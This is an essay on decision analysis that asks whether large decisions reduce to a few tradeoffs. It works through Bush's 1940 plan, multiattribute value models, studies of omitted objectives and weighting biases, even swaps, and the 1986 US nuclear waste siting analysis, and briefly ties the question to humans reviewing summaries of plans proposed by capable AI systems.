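# Do consequential decisions reduce to a few understandable tradeoffs?

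## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Decision analysis is the study of how to choose by listing the options, judging each on the criteria that matter, and deciding how much weight each criterion gets. People who approve large plans seldom see the full analysis, only a short summary of a few options and the main potential gains and losses. The usual defence of this practice is that even a very large decision, once someone understands it, comes down to a few tradeoffs.

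On June 12, 1940, the engineer Vannevar Bush brought President Franklin Roosevelt a plan for a committee to organise American science for war. According to the US Department of Energy's *National Defense Research Committee*, part of an online history of the Manhattan Project, the plan was four short paragraphs on one page, and Roosevelt approved it after ten minutes of discussion. Three days later he appointed Bush chairman and placed the government's existing uranium committee under him. The new committee had about half a million dollars for uranium work. The organisations that later took over this work had $14.6 million and then $2.2 billion, and the last of them built the atomic bomb.

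Later approvals rested on longer documents, which were not always more complete. In June 1942 Bush and his colleague James Conant sent Roosevelt a report on producing a bomb, and he approved it by writing "VB OK FDR" on the cover letter. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Bush and Conant described the plants and the organisation of the research in great detail and predicted a bomb by early 1944, but did not say whether they wanted the weapon as a deterrent, for a first strike or for a demonstration. By then each approval also relied on the previous one. The Department of Energy describes Roosevelt's approval of $500 million in December 1942 as following directly from commitments made the previous January.

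None of this shows whether one page was enough, which depends on what Roosevelt would have decided after a full study and how much better or worse the country would have fared. A full study would also have taken time, and Bush later argued that going through established channels would have meant delay.

The question matters for artificial intelligence because the gap in understanding may become much wider between whoever searches for options and proposes a plan (the planner) and whoever must approve or reject it (the reviewer). Roosevelt could have asked another engineer to check Bush's plan. A person who instructs a highly capable AI system may be unable to foresee what carrying out the instruction will involve, even if the system follows it faithfully, and may know nobody else who can. That person will probably review a summary. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell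 and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed whether an AI that only proposes plans would be safer than one that acts. The answer depends partly on how much a summary can omit before the reviewer's approval stops being a safeguard.

### Options, attributes and weights

We can introduce the vocabulary with a much smaller decision, buying a house. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, compares five houses in four respects, and the table shows three of each. The numbers in brackets are his scores, from 0 for the worst of the five houses in each respect to 100 for the best.

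| Option | Price | Closeness to the centre | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charming house | £180,000 (50) | Zone B (70) | Yes (100) |
| Cheap house | £130,000 (95) | Zone C (0) | No (0) |
| Plain house | £180,000 (50) | Zone B (70) | No (0) |

Each house is an option, one of the courses of action being compared. Price, closeness and character are attributes, the ways in which options are better or worse. Morton, like many analysts, mostly calls them "criteria". A tradeoff is a choice in which gaining on one attribute means giving up something on another. For example, a buyer who chooses the charming house over the cheap one pays an extra £50,000 for character and a more central address.

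The plain house involves no such exchange, because it costs the same as the charming house and is in the same zone but lacks the character. It is dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The options that are not dominated form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In the table, these are the charming house and the cheap house.

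Whether one option dominates another depends on which attributes the table includes. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) compares six options for a fictional crisis response centre. Two are dominated, but the guide advises against deleting them yet, because the table leaves out cost and a dominated option may turn out to be cheaper.

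Ruling out the plain house doesn't require deciding whether price matters more than character, but choosing between the other two houses does. That choice uses weights. A weight is how much a given gain on one attribute counts against gains on the others, and Morton compares weights to exchange rates between currencies. He considers the question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" ill-formed because it leaves out how much money and how many lives. He assigns weights to specific improvements. Cutting the price from £220,000 to £120,000 has a weight of 1, moving from Zone C to Zone A has a weight of 0.85, and gaining character has a weight of 0.30.

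With scores and weights in hand, the additive value model gives each option a single number:

value = sum over all attributes of (weight × score)

The charming house scores (1 × 50) + (0.85 × 70) + (0.30 × 100) = 139.5, the plain house 109.5 and the cheap house 95. The plain house is dominated but still beats the cheap house, which is on the frontier, because being dominated only means that one particular rival is better.

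A weighted sum may also narrow the field further than dominance does, because an option can be on the frontier and still lose under every possible set of weights. Suppose three options score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (40, 40) on two attributes. Neither of the first two dominates the third. But if the weights add up to 1, the third option's weighted sum is always 40, while at least one of the others has a weighted sum of 50 or more.

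### When adding is legitimate

Adding up weighted scores assumes that the value of a gain on one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others, an assumption decision analysts call preferential independence. Morton describes a house buyer for whom no fixed number of points for floor space would be right. If she gets a house cheaply, she has money left for parties and wants the extra room. If the house is expensive, she cannot afford to entertain, and the extra room is only more to clean.

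With two attributes, the Reidemeister condition is an exact test of whether a weighted sum can represent someone's preferences. Suppose that for some buyer, a price rise from £120,000 to £140,000 exactly cancels the gain of going from 500 to 600 square feet, and also the gain of going from 600 to 750. Suppose too that a rise from £180,000 to £190,000 cancels the first gain. If a weighted sum represents her preferences, that rise must also cancel the second, because the two gains are worth the same to her. Given some technical conditions, a weighted sum can represent anyone whose preferences always pass this test. With more attributes, the Government Analysis Function asks that the tradeoff between any two not depend on the level of a third. It warns that when people resist judging one attribute because "it depends" on another, the model probably has the wrong attributes.

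A better list often fixes the problem. One of Morton's buyers wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but once she has one, she hardly cares about the other. Replacing both with "somewhere to exercise" makes adding work again. Other cases need a different formula. Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of life by a factor for its quality. Adding the two would give credit for excellent health that lasts no time.

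Where adding is legitimate, an option's full value is the value of the attributes in the summary plus the remainder, which is the total effect of everything the summary leaves out. The table above is a summary because it omits Morton's fourth attribute, size. He gives size a weight of 0.5, and on his scores it adds 33.5 points to the charming house and 50 to the cheap one. The charming house leads by 44.5 points on the three attributes shown, and the remainder favours the cheap house by 16.5, so the charming house still wins by 28.

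In general, leaving effects out of a summary reverses a choice only if the omitted effects, taken together, favor the other option by more than the lead shown in the summary. The value the reviewer then gives up is the amount by which they exceed that lead. Several small omissions can therefore reverse a choice even if none would do so alone.

### Three claims

Someone who says that a large decision comes down to a few tradeoffs may mean any of three things.

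One version of the claim is that choosing on a few attributes picks the same option as choosing on all of them. To test this same-choice claim, researchers can take decisions for which a full evaluation exists, remove attributes, and count how often the top-ranked option stays the same. They can also do this with many computer-generated sets of options. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice* (Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth, 2005) uses the chance of selecting a best option as one of two measures of a simple rule, which goes through the attributes from the heaviest weight down, eliminating options until one is left. The agreement rate means little without the number of options, since a random pick agrees half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten.

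According to the small-loss claim, simplifying a decision may change which option is chosen, but the chooser loses little as a result. This is weaker than the same-choice claim, which would imply no loss at all if it held in every case. Testing the small-loss claim requires measuring how much value is lost. One relevant finding, known as the flat maximum, is that moving weights away from their best values often changes the result very little.

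The third claim is that people attend to only a few attributes, whatever the decision is like. To test it, an experimenter has to vary how many attributes matter and measure whether people attend to more of them when more matter. A rival account is that people choose a decision strategy partly for its accuracy and partly for the effort it takes. If this account is right, people should consider more attributes when ignoring them would lead to worse choices. *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* examined the account by simulating several strategies, estimating the effort each required and measuring its accuracy against a normative model.

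It is important to keep the attention claim separate from the other two. Managers may sincerely report that every big decision they ever made depended on two or three considerations. But if people narrow every decision to two or three considerations regardless, the report is evidence about managers and almost no evidence about the decisions. Managers would report the same thing even if ignoring the other attributes had done them serious harm.

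### Agreement and loss

Testing the first two claims requires two measures. Agreement is how often the simplified and full methods pick the same option. Loss is the share of the best attainable value that the chooser gives up by using the simplified method.

The loss measure comes from McClelland's *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (1978). Earlier work had compared two sets of weights by the correlation between the overall ratings they produced. McClelland objected that a correlation gives credit for rating every option correctly, including those nobody would choose. For example, any admissions committee can tell an applicant with high test scores and high grades from one with low marks on both. The hard cases are applicants who are strong on one and weak on the other, and a method can rate the whole pool well while getting those wrong. He therefore divided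 the value of the chosen option by the value of the best one available. Loss is 1 minus that fraction.

His police example shows why agreement alone is not enough. Experts had rated 80 kinds of handgun ammunition for a police department on stopping power and on avoiding severe injury. Only three could be the best choice under some weighting of the two attributes, and they scored (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0), with stopping power first. Someone who weights the attributes equally picks the middle bullet. If the correct weight on stopping power is 0.7, the third bullet is best, with a score of 0.70, and the middle one scores 0.45, a loss of about 35 percent. If the correct weight is 0.55, the third bullet is still best, at 0.55, but the middle one scores 0.54, a loss of under 2 percent, even though the choice counts as one disagreement in both cases.

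A percentage loss depends on where the value scale puts its zero. The Government Analysis Function warns that value scores of this kind support comparisons of differences but not of ratios, because the zero is arbitrary. In the example of the three houses, a buyer who looks only at price takes the cheap house, worth 95 against 139.5 for the best, and loses 32 percent. That figure sets zero at an imaginary house that is worst on every attribute. If zero is instead the worst house in the table, which is the cheap one, she loses 100 percent. A loss figure therefore can't be interpreted unless its author states the zero. It also needs a comparison. Picking one of the three houses at random loses 18 percent on average on the first scale, so in this table looking only at price does worse than chance. Baucells and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reporting loss as a difference in value on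 a scale from 0 to 1, though a difference of 0.1 is a larger share of a best option worth 0.5 than of one worth 0.9.

Both yardsticks also depend on the full evaluation being correct. This is harmless in a simulation, where the researcher stipulates the right weights. In practice someone has to supply them, and Morton holds that when objectives conflict there is no right answer to find, so people can only reach a considered decision. A loss figure for a real decision therefore measures loss by the chooser's own stated preferences, and covers only the effects that someone listed. A researcher who deletes size from the house table can compute the resulting loss exactly, but if the roof leaks and nobody has looked, both the full and shortened tables omit the leak, and neither yardstick reflects the error.

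## Listing everything the decision should be judged on

When people list attributes, they miss undiscovered problems such as the leaking roof. They also leave out things they already know and care about, which can make a decision look simpler than it is.

### Objectives before options

Decision analysts advise people to write down what they want before they look at the options. Someone who starts with three houses on a website will probably compare them on whatever the website shows. Ralph Keeney, whose 1976 book with Howard Raiffa is a standard reference on decisions with several objectives, calls starting with what you want value-focused thinking.

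In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) distinguish fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which help them get something else. One student may want knowledge for itself, while another wants it only because it leads to a higher salary. Fundamental objectives are for judging options, and means objectives are mainly useful for thinking up new options.

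An objectives hierarchy is a tree that breaks a broad aim into things someone can measure. A town replacing its sewage works might divide "a good system" into low cost, clean water and little disturbance to residents, then divide low cost into construction and running costs, both in euros. Analysts score the options on the entries at the bottom of the tree, which are the attributes. When an objective is hard to measure, analysts often use a stand-in, which can mislead. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*, describe a 1987 experiment on pollution control in which participants gave too much weight to emission levels and too little to the illness they stood for.

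Marttunen and colleagues also counted how many attributes analysts use. They collected 61 hierarchies from 59 papers on environmental and energy decisions in 25 countries, most of them about water or energy planning. The lists had 3 to 51 attributes, with a mean of 14.6 and a median of 13. The researchers deliberately picked cases of many sizes, so these averages may not be typical of the field. The table shows how the weights, which add up to 1 in each analysis, get smaller as lists grow.

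| Attributes in the analysis | Number of analyses | Average weight | Share of weights at 0.05 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 3 | 0.26 | 4% |
| 6 to 10 | 19 | 0.12 | 20% |
| 11 to 15 | 20 | 0.07 | 46% |
| More than 15 | 19 | 0.04 | 70% |

If 20 attributes matter equally, each has a weight of 0.05, so a small weight in a long list doesn't show that an attribute is trivial. In three of the analyses, which had between 17 and 27 attributes, the five to eight lightest together weighed as much as the heaviest, so dropping them all as minor would be as large an omission as dropping the most important attribute.

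### What people leave out

Bond and colleagues tested how many of their own objectives people can list for a decision that matters to them. They asked 62 MBA students to imagine choosing a business school again and to write down every relevant objective. The students then saw a list of 28 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of these they had already written down in some form.

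The average student ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided, and 71 percent of the students had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest. Because students might have ranked their own ideas higher out of pride, the researchers repeated the study with 70 executive MBA students and waited a week before asking for the ranking. In that group, 79 percent had missed at least one of their top five objectives, and 35 percent had missed the most important one.

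More time did not solve the problem. In a third study, 28 students who were about to choose a summer internship had a week to think, got a reminder halfway through and were encouraged to consult other people. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives that they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed 7.4.

Keeney had seen much the same in business. In 1995 he began helping the disc-drive maker Seagate set objectives for a software company it was building from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each and let them amend their lists of objectives afterwards. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, but the average executive had named only 14, and just one had named more than half. The group agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted to achieve.

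The master lists might inflate these numbers, because ticking a box takes no effort. To check this, the researchers in the internship study added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the rating task. Students gave it only 2.9, so they were not rating everything highly. Students could also match one entry of their own to several on the master list. The researchers thought they did this too generously, which would mean they had omitted more than these numbers show.

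A better objection is that the master lists mixed means with ends. The internship list included improving one's résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company, and a student might want all three for the sake of one good job. Missing one while listing another may do little harm. "Half the objectives" is therefore a count of phrases, some of which overlap. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions.

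### Getting a fuller list

Two years later, the same researchers looked for remedies in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010). They first asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster for their room. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough.

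The largest experiment tested six ways of asking people to try again at listing their objectives. The 295 MBA students first listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, and the researchers then randomly assigned each student one of the instructions in the table. All but the first instruction began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives and that the missing ones are just as important.

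| Instruction for the second attempt | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any, using four named categories | 3.56 |

Asking people to check their work did almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from the warning, and a higher target produced longer lists. Students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones (7.2 against 7.3). The real gains are probably smaller than those in the table, which counts lines of writing. In an experiment with doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic, a second attempt, with categories, added 4.5 lines but only 2.9 further objectives on the master list.

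Seeing examples did not help students list their objectives and may have hurt. Students who saw four sample objectives before writing their own later found, on average, 10.8 on the master list that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. The researchers point to memory experiments in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. This could also happen to a reviewer who reads the planner's list of considerations before writing one. Bond and colleagues recommend that each person first list objectives alone, try to double the number, and then combine lists with others.

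### Gaps that readers do not notice

An early experiment suggests that readers often can't tell when a list is incomplete, which is one reason for planners to worry about omissions. Engineers use fault trees to sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew up trees with four to eight branches for a car that fails to start, and tested how changes to the trees affected people's judgments. People were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out.

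A fault tree can include a branch for "all other" problems. If someone deletes the battery branch, the probability of a flat battery should move to "all other". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people move only part of it. They tested whether this happens because the missing causes don't come to mind, because the "all other" branch is ambiguous, or because of how credible people find the story that comes with the tree.

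People were judging the likelihood of causes listed in a fault tree, so the parallel with objectives is indirect. Still, ending a summary with "other considerations" probably does little to remind a reviewer what is missing.

All this weakens one common argument that big decisions reduce to a few tradeoffs. Suppose a manager lists six attributes, notices that three of them determine the choice, and concludes that the decision was simple. If the manager resembles the students, the list omits several attributes of similar importance, and analyzing the six cannot show whether the missing ones would have changed the choice. A statistical model of the manager's choices may not help either. Suppose students choose schools partly for their location but never mention it, and well-located schools also tend to rank highly. A model that includes only ranking will then attribute some of location's effect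 to ranking, making ranking look more decisive than it is.

### When the list is too long

The simplest danger of listing everything is double counting. In Morton's full house table, with size included, the charming house beat the cheap one by 28 points. Suppose the buyer adds "monthly mortgage payment" as a further attribute, with the same scores and weight as price. That gives the charming house another 50 points and the cheap house another 95, so the cheap house now wins by 17. But the buyer has learned nothing, because the mortgage payment follows from the price. Asking why each objective matters, as Bond and colleagues advise analysts to do, can expose such duplicates.

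Dividing an attribute into parts can also change the result, even if the parts don't overlap. Suppose someone starts by weighting every listed attribute equally, so cost and environment get 0.5 each. An analyst then replaces environment with water, air and wildlife. If the person again weights every entry equally, the environment's total weight rises to 0.75 and cost's falls to 0.25, although neither the options nor the person's values have changed.

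People don't weight quite so mechanically, but experiments have found a tendency in this direction, known as the splitting bias. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives described by three to six attributes. Under several weighting techniques, people gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. The effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options. *Fault Trees* similarly found that a cause of car trouble seemed more important to people when they saw it as two branches instead of one. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, attribute the bias to people starting from equal weights and adjusting too little,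 and offer a model for correcting it.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far this describes individuals. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, show that averages over large groups drift towards equal weights even when individual weights are far from equal, so a biased average may not mean that individuals are biased. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports that dividing an attribute can raise or lower its weight. Training is only a partial remedy. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, instructed students and local residents before they weighted attributes for regulating a lake and river system. *Structuring Effects in Environmental Decision Models*, a thesis on the regulation of Finland's Lake Päijänne, reports that instruction did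 not prevent the bias, though most students showed little or none.

In practice, analysts usually ask people to weight the main headings first and then divide each heading's weight among the entries below it. In the example above, cost would keep its 0.5, and water, air and wildlife would get about 0.17 each. But this method penalises any attribute that shares a heading with many others. Marttunen and colleagues looked for this pattern in 103 sets of weights from 23 of their cases whose headings had unequal numbers of entries. In 71 percent of the sets, the average entry under the smallest heading outweighed the average entry under the largest. In 32 percent, the difference in weight nearly matched the difference in number of entries, as it would if people had given both headings about the same total.

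These figures don't prove bias, because nobody knows the participants' true weights, and an analyst may leave a heading undivided because its one entry, such as cost, is important. People also gave different headings different weights. In another set of cases, the heaviest heading averaged 0.43 and the lightest 0.15, and only 5 percent of the sets had nearly equal weights. The layout of the tree probably shifts people's weights without determining them.

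The bigger difficulty for the claim that a few tradeoffs are enough is that the number of attributes depends on how finely someone divides them. The 61 hierarchies averaged 4.7 main headings and 14.6 attributes, so one person could say such a decision involves five considerations and another could say fifteen. The shorter description is adequate only if someone has worked out how to combine the attributes under each heading. Otherwise a heading may hide a tradeoff. If one plan is better for water and another for wildlife, a single line for "environment" can show them as equal, and a reviewer who reads only that line won't know they differ.

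## Dropping attributes without changing the choice

A list complete enough to trust is usually too long to hold in mind, but some entries can be dropped without changing which option wins. In September 1772, Benjamin Franklin described a way to do this, which he called "Moral or Prudential Algebra", in a letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was deciding whether to leave his congregation for a post with Lord Shelburne. Franklin divided a sheet of paper into Pro and Con columns, listed reasons over three or four days, and then estimated the weight of each. If a reason on one side seemed equal to a reason on the other, he struck out both, and if one reason in favour seemed equal to two against, he struck out all three. The remaining reasons showed which side was stronger.

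The name fits because taking equal amounts from both sides of a comparison doesn't change which side wins or by how much. As with any weighted sum, this works only if the weights of the reasons can be added. Also, Franklin could cancel only reasons that happened to balance. His two columns suit accepting or refusing a single proposal, not choosing among several.

### Removals that need no tradeoff

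With several options, a decision maker can drop some options and attributes regardless of anyone's values. They can drop a dominated option if the list of attributes is complete. They can drop an attribute if all the remaining options score the same on it, because it adds the same amount to every total. Dropping a dominated option can also let them drop an attribute, since that option may have been the only one that differed on it.

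Merging is safe when two entries measure the same thing, as the house price and the mortgage payment did, or when they share a unit, as construction and running costs do. But merging water quality with wildlife requires a value judgment.

Dropping an attribute on which all the options are equal also relies on preferential independence, meaning that the level of that attribute doesn't affect the tradeoffs among the others. Suppose every plan for a new sewage works closes the only road to the river for a year. Clean water for swimmers is worth less that year, so the closure still matters when deciding how much to pay for clean water.

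### Even swaps

Several attributes usually remain after these removals, measured in units that can't be compared directly. Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa (2020), in *Even Swaps*, first published in 1998, point out that a choice with a single objective is easy. For example, someone who wants the cheapest flight to San Francisco only has to compare fares. Their method reduces a choice with several objectives to a choice with one. In an even swap, as Aalto University's *Smart Choices* summarises it, the chooser makes two options equal on one attribute and compensates for the change on another. The first attribute then no longer separates the options and can be dropped. An even swap lets the chooser create reasons that cancel, which Franklin had to find.

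Suppose the town that is replacing its sewage works has four plans. The figures here are invented.

| Attribute | Rebuild | New site | Pipeline | Two small plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (€ million) | 40 | 52 | 47 | 54 |
| Days a year the river is unfit for swimming | 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Homes within range of the smell | 150 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Woodland cleared (hectares) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
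| Months of road closures | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The new site matches the two small plants on woodland and beats them on everything else, so the two small plants are dominated and can be eliminated. The three remaining plans all close roads for six months, so road closures can be dropped as well. Neither step requires anyone to judge how much any attribute is worth.

Woodland is the easiest remaining attribute to remove. The council decides that saving the five hectares at the new site would be worth €2 million, and saving the two along the pipeline €1 million. It therefore treats the new site as costing €54 million and the pipeline as costing €48 million, with neither clearing any woodland. All three plans are now equal on woodland, so the council can drop it from the comparison.

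The next attribute is smell. Rebuilding on the old site leaves 150 homes in range, against 30 for the other plans. The council judges that sparing 120 homes is worth €9 million, or €75,000 a home, so it treats rebuilding as a €49 million plan with 30 homes in range. Smell is now equal across the plans and can be dropped, which leaves two attributes.

| Attribute | Rebuild | New site | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
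| Cost after swaps (€ million) | 49 | 54 | 48 |
| Days a year the river is unfit for swimming | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The pipeline did not dominate rebuilding at the start, but it now beats it on both cost and unfit days, so the council never has to decide what eight days of swimming are worth. The council still has to compare the pipeline with the new site, which has four fewer unfit days. If it would accept four more unfit days to save €2 million, the new site can be treated as a €52 million plan with 12 unfit days. The two plans then differ only in cost, and the pipeline is €4 million cheaper.

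The calculation also shows how far the council could misjudge its own values before the answer changed. The new site would be the best choice only if four days of swimming a year were worth more than €6 million. Rebuilding would be worth considering again if sparing the 120 homes were worth less than €8 million.

A short memo to the mayor might accurately say that the choice comes down to €6 million against four swimming days a year. But only €5 million of that is an actual difference in cost. The other €1 million is what the council thinks the woodland is worth. A mayor who decides from the memo also accepts the council's prices for trees and smells, probably without seeing them.

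### Importance depends on the range

Smell had no influence on the last comparison because both remaining plans left 30 homes in range, even though some councillors may care about it more than anything else on the list. Analysts allow for this with swing weights, which, like Morton's weights for the houses, measure the gain from moving from the worst option to the best on an attribute. To set them, a person imagines an option that is worst on everything, picks the attribute they would most like to move from worst to best, gives that change 100 points and rates the other changes against it.

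A simpler way to weight the objectives is to have people divide 100 points among them by general importance, but the Department of Energy's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) warns that this is likely to produce inaccuracies. The department preferred to find pairs of outcomes that a person considers equally good and calculate the weights from those.

So an attribute can matter most in general but have no effect on a particular choice. A passenger choosing among three airlines with equally good safety records will choose on price and departure time, even if safety matters more to them. Conversely, an attribute that people consider unimportant may settle a choice because the options differ so much on it.

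### Five sites for nuclear waste

The department's paper was preparation for one of the largest public uses of these methods. A 1982 law required the US government to nominate at least five sites for an underground nuclear waste repository, then recommend three to the President for detailed study with exploratory shafts. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*, put the cost of studying each site at up to $1 billion.

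The Department of Energy (1986) compared the sites on 14 attributes for the period before the repository closes. Eight were kinds of death, classified by whether they occurred among workers or the public, at the repository or in transport, and from radiation or other causes. The other six were damage to scenery, historical sites, wildlife and local communities, and the costs of the repository and transport. Panels of specialists estimated the effects at each site, and four senior managers supplied the value judgments. The managers treated a death among the public as equal to $4 million of extra cost and a worker's death as equal to $1 million. They valued eliminating the worst level of harm to local communities at $500 million.

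The analysts had already shortened the list. They left out air pollution because it mattered only through its effects on health, scenery and wildlife, which were already listed. They left out injuries because these would probably rise and fall with deaths, and they checked this omission by giving deaths much more weight. One of the 14 attributes, deaths among the public from causes other than radiation at the repository, was zero at all five sites, so they could have left it out too.

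The managers had priced every effect, so the analysts could express each site as a single cost, in effect swapping everything into dollars. The table groups the results in millions of dollars, and a lower total is better.

| Site | Deaths | Environment and communities | Repository cost | Transport cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 83 | 71 | 7,500 | 1,400 | 9,054 |
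| Richton Dome, Mississippi | 64 | 139 | 9,000 | 970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith, Texas | 74 | 119 | 9,500 | 1,120 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | 80 | 220 | 10,400 | 1,240 | 11,940 |
| Hanford, Washington | 120 | 23 | 12,900 | 1,450 | 14,492 |

Under the managers' values, 13 of the 14 attributes could be dropped without changing the ranking of the five sites, because repository cost alone puts them in the same order. Cost determines the order because the sites differ by $5.45 billion in cost, while the difference in expected deaths is worth only $56 million at the managers' prices. Those deaths, mostly from mining and traffic accidents, range from about 39 at Richton Dome to about 72 at Hanford.

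Written as weights that add up to 1, on the ranges the analysts used, the same judgments give repository cost 0.75, transport cost 0.20, and all eight kinds of death together less than 0.02. These weights combine the dollar value placed on a death with the number of deaths at stake, which was small, so they don't show that the department cared little about lives. The department found weights in this form difficult to interpret and reported dollars per unit instead.

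Davis Canyon could be eliminated with hardly any analysis. Richton Dome was at least as good on every attribute except radiation deaths among the public near the repository, where Davis Canyon was better by about 0.6 of a death. A single swap, worth about $2.4 million, leaves Davis Canyon dominated by Richton Dome, and the swap would have to be worth hundreds of times as much to change that result.

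The ranking was also stable. The order of the sites stayed the same when the analysts raised and lowered the estimates, changed the attitude to risk, doubled the value of avoiding harm to communities, or made every death count 25 times as much. On the department's figures, Richton Dome would overtake Yucca Mountain only if a death counted about 60 times as much as the managers said. In one of the few cases that changed the order, the analysts set Hanford's cost at the bottom of its range and left the other sites' costs unchanged, which put Hanford just ahead of Richton Dome. The department thought this very unlikely, because whatever made one repository cheaper would probably make the others cheaper too.

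The rules for choosing a site put long-term safety first, but the five sites hardly differed on it. The department scored them from 99.76 to 99.99 on a scale of 0 to 100. Hanford had the highest expected releases of radioactive material over 10,000 years, at about two thousandths of the legal limit.

### What the department chose

On May 28, 1986, the Secretary of Energy announced Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford as the three sites for detailed study, and ExchangeMonitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) reported that the President had approved them. The analysis had ranked these sites first, third and last.

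The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gives the reasons for the department's choice of sites. Cost controlled the overall ranking, but the department's guidelines placed cost among the least important considerations, and the estimates were still preliminary. Without costs, Hanford ranks first, Yucca Mountain second and Deaf Smith third. The department chose these three sites, which are the top three on the 12 attributes that had almost no effect on the full ranking.

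Some of this reasoning is sound. The government was deciding which sites to study, and studying Hanford would cost about as much as studying the others. It would pay Hanford's higher construction cost only if it later chose to build there. The sites also had three different types of rock, so a flaw in one type would not rule out all three.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. The guidelines classed cost as unimportant without specifying the size of the cost difference, an error that swing weights are designed to prevent. The department argued that Hanford's disadvantage would shrink if analysts discounted spending in the distant future, but it had chosen not to discount in its own analysis, saying this would add no insight.

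The choice between Deaf Smith and Richton Dome is the hardest to defend, since both sites are salt and rock type didn't distinguish them. The department reported a "slight preference" for Richton Dome in the full ranking, worth $640 million, and a "slight preference" for Deaf Smith in the ranking without costs, worth about $10 million. It also noted that Deaf Smith usually ranked in the top three across various groupings of attributes, while Richton Dome ranged from first to fourth. However, Richton Dome beat Deaf Smith in seven of the 11 published groupings. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because the groupings overlap and an analyst can always add more.

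In *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, Weiner and Quiggle kept the department's estimates for each site but replaced its managers' value judgments with those of 15 students at a college of environmental studies. The students' values ranked Richton Dome first, followed by Deaf Smith, Yucca Mountain, Hanford and Davis Canyon. Cost no longer drove the result, and some students could not imagine a cost that was too high. The exercise was small, with about three students behind each judgment, and it did not test how stable the ranking was. Still, it shows a limit on shortening by swaps. Anyone who accepts the facts and the list of attributes can validly remove a dominated option or an attribute on which all the options are equal, but removing 13 attributes because cost outweighs them is valid only for people who accept the dollar values the managers put on them.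 If the students had used repository cost as a shortcut, they would have picked Yucca Mountain, which their own values put third.

None of this settled where the waste would go. In 1987 Congress directed the department to study only Yucca Mountain. Weiner and Quiggle remark that Congress used no methodical analysis and apparently based the decision on a single attribute, political feasibility.

### When a removed attribute comes back

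Every removal in this section depends on the options being compared. Suppose an engineer offers the town a fifth plan, to rebuild the old works with covered tanks. It would cost €42 million, leave the river unfit for swimming on 12 days a year, put 30 homes in range of the smell and clear no woodland. On the remaining attributes, it is €6 million cheaper than the pipeline and otherwise equal. But it would close roads for 20 months, and the council had dropped road closures from the comparison because every surviving plan closed them for six. If the council compares the new plan only on the remaining attributes, it will miss the plan's main drawback.

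The council could have guarded against this by recording the level at which it dropped each attribute, for example "road closures, six months under every plan". It could then easily check a new plan against the dropped attributes as well as the remaining ones. The same record would help with the waste sites, where long-term safety dropped out because all five sites were far inside the legal limit. If someone had proposed a sixth site expected to release close to the limit, safety could have decided the choice.

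Adding a site with thousands of expected deaths would make the weight of 0.02 for deaths meaningless, because that number depended on the old ranges. The managers could still use the price of $4 million for a death among the public, though they might want to reconsider it with so many lives at stake.

An attribute can also be missing because the analysts compared the wrong things. The department had to choose three of five sites, which makes ten possible combinations, but its analysis scored the sites one at a time. Variety of rock is a property of a combination, so it could not be among the 14 attributes. The department knew this and left variety to a later step. Requiring three types of rock would by itself have put Hanford, the only basalt site, among the three, although Hanford came last in every version of the full ranking that the analysts considered likely.

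## Setting weights, and when they matter

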